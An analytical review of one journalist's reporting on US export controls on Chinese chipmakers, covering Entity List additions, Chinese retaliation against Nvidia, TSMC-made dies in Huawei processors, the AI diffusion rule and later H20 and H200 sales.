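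These explanations are compatible. If Japan was going to let Tokyo Electron keep supplying CXMT, a US listing would have taken business from American companies without stopping CXMT's growth. So Japanese opposition probably mattered, but Che Pan's sources do not establish that it was the main cause.

SCMP's headline overstated the case by saying that the US had "exempted" some Chinese firms. CXMT still faced the China-wide equipment controls and the 2022 limits on supplies to advanced DRAM plants. But its absence from the Entity List left a gap in the memory controls, because CXMT was planning to mass-produce HBM2 and could keep buying some foreign equipment that a listing would have blocked.

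### Beijing's response and the Nvidia case

China's commerce ministry responded on 3 December by banning exports to the US of gallium, germanium and other minerals used in chips and electronics. WorldECR (2024) described the measure as restrictions on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

The same day, four state-backed industry bodies advised their members against buying American chips. Xinmei Shen, Coco Feng and Che Pan reported that the bodies represented internet companies, chipmakers, carmakers and communications network operators, and that the appeal could hurt Nvidia, Qualcomm and Intel. They wrote in their opening that the bodies had told members to "shun" US suppliers, but the headline used the word "caution". The difference matters to companies that still need Nvidia's chips, because advice to be cautious leaves them free to buy. Industry associations cannot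 ban imports, but four of them issuing such advice on the same day looks like a coordinated signal. Their statements also made public the kind of advice that Chinese officials had been giving companies privately that autumn.

On 9 December the State Administration for Market Regulation, China's antitrust regulator, opened a case against Nvidia on suspicion of breaking the antimonopoly law in connection with its $6.9 billion purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking equipment. The regulator had approved the purchase with conditions in 2020. Xinmei Shen and Che Pan called the case an apparent response to the US chip restrictions. CSIS later reported that, according to several foreign officials, Chinese diplomats had privately admitted that such cases were retaliation and not based on the merits.

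A day later, Che Pan and Ann Cao reported that experts thought the fine could reach US$1 billion. According to Asia Financial, the law allows a fine of 1 to 10 per cent of the previous year's sales, and 10 per cent of Nvidia's sales in China in its 2024 financial year was $1.03 billion. Liu Xu, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told SCMP that the regulator could multiply the penalty by two to five in an especially serious case, for a total of $2.89 billion. Liu seems to have used an earlier year's sales. Five times $1.03 billion would be about $5.2 billion, whereas $2.89 billion is close to five times 10 per cent of the $5.8 billion that Caixin (2025) gives as Nvidia's China revenue for 2023.

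The regulator announced in September 2025 that Nvidia had broken the law by failing to meet the conditions of the Mellanox approval. According to JURIST's *China finds Nvidia violated antimonopoly law in preliminary probe* (2025), the finding was preliminary and the regulator planned to investigate further before setting a penalty. Fortune (2025) reported that many observers again saw the action as a protest against US export controls. That November, after the two countries reached a trade agreement, the White House said that China would take steps to end its investigations of American chip companies.

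The Mellanox conditions have since caused Nvidia trouble in Washington too. In December 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, said Nvidia had promised to keep critical technology out of the US to win China's approval. *Nvidia agreed to keep key tech outside US to secure China's approval* (2026) reports that Moolenaar attributed the claim to a closed-door interview with Nvidia's general counsel, but did not identify the technology or say whether the promise still applied. Nvidia declined to comment. The regulator had kept two of its seven conditions secret, and Reuters could not establish whether the promise was one of them. The public conditions required Nvidia to keep supplying Chinese customers, which is hard to reconcile with US rules that stop it from selling them its best chips.

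### Empyrean and the other listed companies

The newly listed companies responded much more calmly than the government. Ann Cao and Che Pan reported on 3 December that the companies had described the effect on their business as manageable in corporate filings. Caixin's *Chinese Chip Firms Play Down Impact of New U.S. Export Curbs* (2024) reported that Naura expected no material effect and that Wingtech's first legal assessment was that the impact would be relatively limited. These were early estimates, and the companies had an interest in reassuring shareholders. An analyst told Caixin that revenue in 2025 would hold up reasonably well, but that developing the next generation of products without American components would be harder.

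Empyrean Technology, a Beijing company, is China's main alternative to Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens EDA, which dominate the market for chip design software. BIS gave it seven entries under its Chinese name, Huada Jiutian, and an eighth for its South Korean business. Empyrean told investors the impact was "generally controllable". It said its core technology came from its own patents and research, according to Caixin, and that it would speed up work on local versions of its tools. Its claim about the impact was plausible, because the Entity List restricts what Empyrean can buy but does not stop it from selling software in China. The same US rule gave Chinese chip designers a new reason to look for a local supplier.

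Cao and Che Pan noted that Empyrean's shares rose 3 per cent on the morning of 3 December, but the shares ended the day down 1.97 per cent, according to Caixin. Both movements are too small to show what investors thought of the company's addition to the Entity List.

Empyrean came under state control a week after BIS listed it. Che Pan reported, citing a company filing of 9 December, that Empyrean had ceded control to its largest state-owned shareholder. *Empyrean Technology gives control to CEC after U.S. blacklisting*, in Tom's Hardware, identifies that shareholder as China Electronics Corporation (CEC). Chen, in *EDA leader Empyrean gains support from state-owned enterprise*, wrote instead that CEC would become the largest shareholder. These are different changes, since an existing shareholder can gain control of a board without buying more shares.

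Che Pan interpreted the handover as a sign of growing government oversight of the chip industry. Notebookcheck's *China's leading chip design firm transfers control* (2024) reports that Empyrean planned to use CEC's connections with government bodies and state-owned companies to keep its business running. Both accounts can be right, because a state owner can bring in customers and also direct the company.

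It is less clear whether the US listing caused the change. In mid-November, Che Pan had reported a similar change at JCET, China's largest chip-packaging company, where three directors left the board after a state conglomerate became the major shareholder. BIS did not list JCET in December. State groups were already taking control of chip companies before the new rule, and Empyrean may have been discussing the move before it was listed. Still, the handover suggests Empyrean wanted more protection than its calm filing had implied.

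In May 2025 the Trump administration stopped exports of chip design software to China. The ban lasted little more than a month, but The Wire China reported that it had benefited Chinese developers in Empyrean's industry.

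## Supply through third countries, the AI diffusion rule and later controls

The rules of 2022 to 2024 mainly restricted what companies could sell directly to China. A Chinese buyer could still order from a foreign foundry through another company, or buy Nvidia's chips from a dealer in a country where they were sold freely. Che Pan reported on both routes from October 2024, and BIS issued rules against both in January 2025.

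### TSMC parts in a Huawei processor

Huawei's Ascend 910B was by then the most popular Chinese alternative to Nvidia's AI chips, although Huawei had never formally launched it or disclosed who made it. According to heise online's *Surprise*, TechInsights bought a Huawei Atlas 300T A2 accelerator card, sanded down its processor and found dies (the pieces of silicon that carry a chip's circuits) made by TSMC. TSMC was supposed to have stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, when US restrictions took effect.

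Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies' latest AI processors were made by TSMC* (2024) reported the finding on 22 October, citing unnamed people who knew about the teardown. A day later, Che Pan cited TechInsights' own report and wrote that the finding raised fresh questions about whether Huawei had skirted the sanctions.

The teardown did not show who had ordered the dies. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since the 2020 cut-off, and Huawei said it had produced no chips through TSMC since then. TSMC's statement could be true if another company had placed the order, or if Huawei was using up old stock. Then Reuters reported that TSMC had stopped supplying a customer after one of that customer's chips turned up in a Huawei product. In Fortune's *TSMC cuts off customer secretly funneling chips to Huawei* (2024), Taiwan's economic ministry said that TSMC had told it about the incident and that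 the client had received no shipments since 11 October. This made an order through an intermediary a much more likely explanation than old stock.

Che Pan's second story, of 27 October, is more useful because it set out what was still unknown. According to the version in The Korea Times, *TSMC tech in Huawei's AI chips raises questions about 'porous' supply chain* (2024), nobody had established how long the customer had worked with TSMC or how many chips were involved. It was also unclear whether the customer had any relationship with Huawei, or whether the dies TechInsights found had come through that customer. There was therefore good evidence of a leak, but no evidence of its size, when Arisa Liu called the sanctions "porous" in the same story.

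Industry insiders told Che Pan that the incident showed China still had difficulty making advanced chips. SMIC had already made a 7-nanometre chip for a Huawei phone in 2023, so the difficulty was probably in making enough of them. Bloomberg interpreted the finding the same way. Che Pan noted that official Chinese media had largely ignored the discovery. The news was awkward because the Ascend chips were central to China's campaign for self-sufficiency.

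### TSMC's halt and the break with PowerAIR

On 8 November Che Pan reported that, starting the following week, TSMC would stop accepting orders for chips at 7 nanometres or below from its graphics-processor and AI-accelerator clients in mainland China. The story relied on one unnamed source, who described a notice that TSMC had sent to clients.

Two days later, Freifeld and Potkin reported the reason in *US ordered TSMC to halt shipments to China*. The US Commerce Department had sent TSMC a letter restricting exports of such chips to China from that Monday. Like the earlier story, theirs had only one source. But the two stories described different documents and agreed on the type of chip, the manufacturing level and the timing, so they support each other better than two accounts of the same letter would.

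By 12 November the description had softened, with Che Pan and Wency Chen writing that TSMC had "paused" its 7-nanometre service for "some" AI chip clients and that Chinese chip designers were waiting anxiously for further news. The designers had no factories of their own, and SMIC, the obvious local alternative, was already making chips for Huawei. Che Pan later reported that the halt weighed on a large annual chip forum in Beijing, although the message there was that China should still be "bullish" about advanced chips and generative AI.

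Beijing treated the halt as both a trade issue and a Taiwan issue. Zhu Fenglian, a spokeswoman for China's Taiwan Affairs Office, accused Washington of "playing the Taiwan card" and hurting Taiwanese businesses, according to Digital Watch's *TSMC halts advanced chip exports to China amid US order, reports said*.

The most original of these stories is *TSMC cuts ties with Singapore firm over chip found in Huawei processor*, published on 10 January 2025. Che Pan (2025) cited three sources who said TSMC had dropped a client called PowerAIR after checking its customers. Reporters had already named one other company in connection with the Huawei case, the Beijing chip designer Sophgo. Reuters had reported that a chip Sophgo ordered from TSMC matched one in the 910B. Sophgo and its affiliate Bitmain, which supplies bitcoin-mining equipment, denied doing business with Huawei.

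Che Pan checked the Singapore business registry, so the report did not rely only on its sources. PowerAIR had existed only since September 2023. Its registered office was in a downtown skyscraper, and its stated business was engineering design and consultancy. It had no official website or listed telephone number, and SCMP could not reach it. TSMC and Huawei did not respond.

PowerAIR was registered too late to be the client TSMC cut off in October, which Taiwan's economic ministry had described as a customer since before the 2020 deadline. PowerAIR is also unlikely to have supplied the dies for the first 910Bs, because the chip came out in 2023 and a foundry takes months to make an advanced chip. If it did pass chips to Huawei, it probably joined a supply route that already existed.

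On 15 January BIS added PowerAIR, Sophgo and several Sophgo subsidiaries to the Entity List. According to the Federal Register (2025) notice, the companies had supported or contributed to advanced computing chips that further China's weapons and surveillance programmes. The listing confirms that US officials were concerned about PowerAIR, as Che Pan's story implied, but it does not prove that PowerAIR's chips reached Huawei.

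On the same day, BIS issued a rule on the checks that foundries must make, announced in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025). CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* connects the rule to the TSMC chips that had reached Huawei. Che Pan had written on 10 January that Washington was expected to formalise the 7-nanometre restrictions before Biden left office, which proved broadly right.

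One of Che Pan's sources said the tighter checks also affected the AI chip start-ups Enflame, MetaX and Iluvatar Corex, which nobody had accused of helping Huawei. TSMC had a commercial reason to keep such clients, since mainland China was its largest source of revenue after the US. Analysts expected sales there of $10.4 billion in 2024, about 12 per cent of TSMC's total.

### Advance reports of a worldwide rule

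Che Pan's story of 12 December 2024 covered the other route, buying finished GPUs through third countries. Two people familiar with the matter said Washington would issue a rule on worldwide GPU shipments before the end of the month. The story, which also ran in the Times of Oman as *US plans curb on countries' advanced semiconductor access* (2024), described a "country cap" on shipments to particular places and a worldwide licensing system with exceptions and reporting requirements. One source called the cap "complex", and it was unclear how it would work.

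The story cited a source in the Shenzhen trade who said that smugglers carried chips into China piece by piece. The source also said that the price of an Nvidia 4090, a consumer GPU barred from export to China, had risen sharply in recent weeks. The source was not worried about the coming rule, which was meant to stop such smuggling, and expected more chips to arrive from other Asian countries or directly from the US.

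The other evidence was that Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue rose from 15.5 to 22 per cent over three quarters. This is weaker than it looks, because Nvidia's figures by country depend on where it bills a customer, and the chips may go elsewhere. Che Pan also wrote that Singapore and Malaysia "are not covered by US export controls". That is too broad. Anyone who sends a restricted chip from Singapore to China needs a US licence, although there was no limit on how many chips could reach Singapore.

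The White House did not release the rule by the end of December. On 3 January Che Pan reported that it might come in Biden's last week in office. UNN's summary of the story, *The US may impose new restrictions on China's AI chips*, attributes the postponement to US budget problems that had delayed the expert review. The White House released the rule on 13 January, exactly a week before Biden left office, which matched Che Pan's second forecast.

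The December story was also right about the rule's main content and the word "diffusion", which became part of the rule's name. It did not mention that the rule would restrict exports of the weights of the most advanced closed AI models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

A later forecast was less accurate. In the PowerAIR story, a person briefed on the rule said Washington was wary of openly stating a country cap, for diplomatic reasons. But BIS published the allocations on its website, in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), and promised to update them as countries used them up. The source may still have been right about the diplomatic worry, since BIS gave the countries under the cap the same basic allowance, which avoided ranking them against one another.

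### How the diffusion rule worked

The rule divided the world into three groups:

- **Tier 1** was the United States and 18 close partners, which could buy AI chips without restriction.
- **Tier 2** was most of the world. Its members could buy chips within limits.
- **Tier 3** was China, Macau, Russia and 20 other countries. BIS would presume denial of their licence applications.

BIS set the Tier 2 limit in total processing performance, the measure it had used for individual chips since 2022. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the basic allowance as 790 million for each country. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so a country could import about 50,000 of them, or about 25,000 of a chip twice as powerful.

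Singapore was in Tier 2. A Singaporean company could buy 1,000 H100s without the seller needing a licence because, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), orders of up to about 1,700 advanced GPUs were exempt and did not count towards the national limit. For an order of 10,000, the seller would need a licence, and the order would use a fifth of Singapore's allowance of about 50,000. If Singapore's government signed an agreement to align its export controls and technology security with those of the US, the allowance would double to about 100,000 and the order would use a tenth.

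A company could also avoid the national limit by meeting US security standards and becoming a "National Verified End User", which gave it a separate allowance of up to 320,000 advanced GPUs over two years. Companies from Tier 1 could apply for a more generous "universal" status, which let them place up to 7 per cent of their global AI computing capacity in countries around the world. A Singapore subsidiary with a Chinese parent could not apply for either status.

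These provisions would have restricted large data centres more than the trade that Che Pan's Shenzhen source described. A smuggler who moves a few chips at a time does not need an order of 10,000 and could have stayed well within the small-order exemption. The rule also did not limit sales within the US, which the trader had named as another source of supply.

### Replies from Beijing and the January listings

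Che Pan's SCMP feed has no stories between 10 and 27 January 2025, so it doesn't cover the publication of the diffusion rule or the listing of PowerAIR. *China vows 'necessary measures' after U.S. AI export controls* (2025), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, reported on the day of the rule's release that China's commerce ministry had accused the Biden administration of abusing export controls and harming "companies around the world, including U.S. companies".

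The next day, in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on January 14, 2025* (2025), Guo said that the US was using export controls to "maliciously suppress China". China Daily (2025) reported that a government spokesperson also pointed to opposition from American companies and trade associations. The US Semiconductor Industry Association had commented on the plan on 6 January, a week before its release. Because the rule limited sales to most of the world, Beijing had more potential allies against it than against earlier rules. The emphasis on foreign companies suggests that Chinese officials saw this opportunity.

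SCMP covered the January listings, but not in a story that appears in Che Pan's feed. BIS added 25 companies in China and two in Singapore, according to Report's *Chinese AI firm Zhipu strongly opposes inclusion* (2025), which relays SCMP's account. Ten of the entries were for Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer of large language models, and its subsidiaries. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis. In Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist*, the company also said that it had all the core technology it needed and that the listing would not significantly affect its business. Chinese chip companies had responded similarly to the December listings. Zhipu's claim is harder to accept, since a developer of large models needs a steady supply of powerful chips.

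When Che Pan's by-line returned, the news had moved on to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI start-up. Zhou Xin and Che Pan wrote on 28 January that Nvidia's shares had fallen 17 per cent in a day on fears that models like DeepSeek's would need fewer of the company's advanced chips. The Congressional Research Service notes that DeepSeek used the H800, which Nvidia could sell freely in China until October 2023. DeepSeek's success was therefore evidence about the gap in the 2022 rule, but it could not show whether the diffusion rule would have worked.

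### Withdrawal and a warning about Ascend chips

The diffusion rule, published on 15 January, gave companies 120 days, until 15 May, to comply with most of its requirements. On 13 May, two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule.

On the same day, BIS issued guidance on Huawei's Ascend processors. It had concluded that Huawei developed them in violation of US export controls, and it warned that anyone who used them would violate the controls too. This reasoning follows from the foreign direct product rule, under which a chip that a foundry made for Huawei with American technology and without a licence remains illegal whoever buys it later. Seven months earlier, Che Pan had reported this as an open question about a single processor.

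By then the administration was tightening some controls and loosening others. BIS had added 42 Chinese organisations to the Entity List in March, and in April the administration required a licence to export Nvidia's H20. In August BIS approved sales of the H20 and AMD's MI308 on the condition that the US government receive 15 per cent of the proceeds. Some members of Congress objected to bargaining over security controls, and the Congressional Research Service pointed out that US law forbids BIS to charge fees for export licences.

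Beijing was unenthusiastic about the H20. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip, and Chinese negotiators reportedly asked Washington to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory instead. The request makes sense because Huawei needed that memory for its own processors, while more H20 sales would have helped Nvidia, its main competitor.

### Huawei's plans in the Reuters stories

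On 21 April 2025, shortly after Washington imposed the H20 licence requirement, Fanny Potkin and Che Pan reported for Reuters that Huawei planned to begin mass shipments of its 910C processor as early as May. Two people familiar with the matter said some had already shipped. The chip combined two 910B processors in one package, so it was an advance in assembly more than in manufacturing. The shipments would come just as Chinese companies needed a replacement for the H20.

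One source also told Potkin and Che Pan that at least some 910Cs contained chips TSMC had made for Sophgo. Huawei denied it. In October 2025 TechInsights took several 910Cs apart and concluded that TSMC had made their dies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). The teardowns confirm the source's claim that TSMC made the chips, but they don't establish whether Sophgo was the customer, or whether Huawei was still receiving dies or using a stockpile from before the halt of November 2024.

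In September 2025 Brenda Goh and Che Pan covered a Huawei conference in Shanghai. The company, usually secretive about its chips, promised the Ascend 950 for 2026, the 960 for 2027 and the 970 for 2028, along with large systems linking thousands of processors. Huawei also said it had developed its own high-bandwidth memory. This claim mattered most for the US controls because the December 2024 rule had cut Huawei off from its South Korean suppliers.

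The announcement shows what Huawei wanted customers and officials to believe at a time when Chinese regulators were telling companies to stop buying from Nvidia. Two weeks later, TechInsights' teardowns of the current product found components from Samsung and SK Hynix, including an older generation of high-bandwidth memory, in addition to the TSMC dies. The teardowns do not refute Huawei's plan, since a company can replace foreign parts in its next chip while still depending on them in the present one, but they show how much Huawei still had to replace.

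### H200 sales and remote access

In January 2026 BIS opened the way for exports of Nvidia's H200 to China. The H200 has about the same computing power as the H100, which Washington had barred in 2022, and more than six times that of the H20. The terms include a 25 per cent fee and a volume limit tied to US sales.

CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, estimated that the limit would let China buy up to 850,000 H200s. It put Nvidia's total sales of the chip at two million and assumed that 85 per cent, or 1.7 million, had gone to American customers, so its estimate implies a ceiling of half the American total. The maximum for China is 17 times the basic allowance that the diffusion rule would have given Singapore. Actual sales also depend on US licences and on whether Beijing lets its companies buy.

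Chinese companies could also rent computing power from data centres abroad without importing chips, as the analyst Brady Wang pointed out in 2023. The diffusion rule would have restricted this, but it was withdrawn in May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service.
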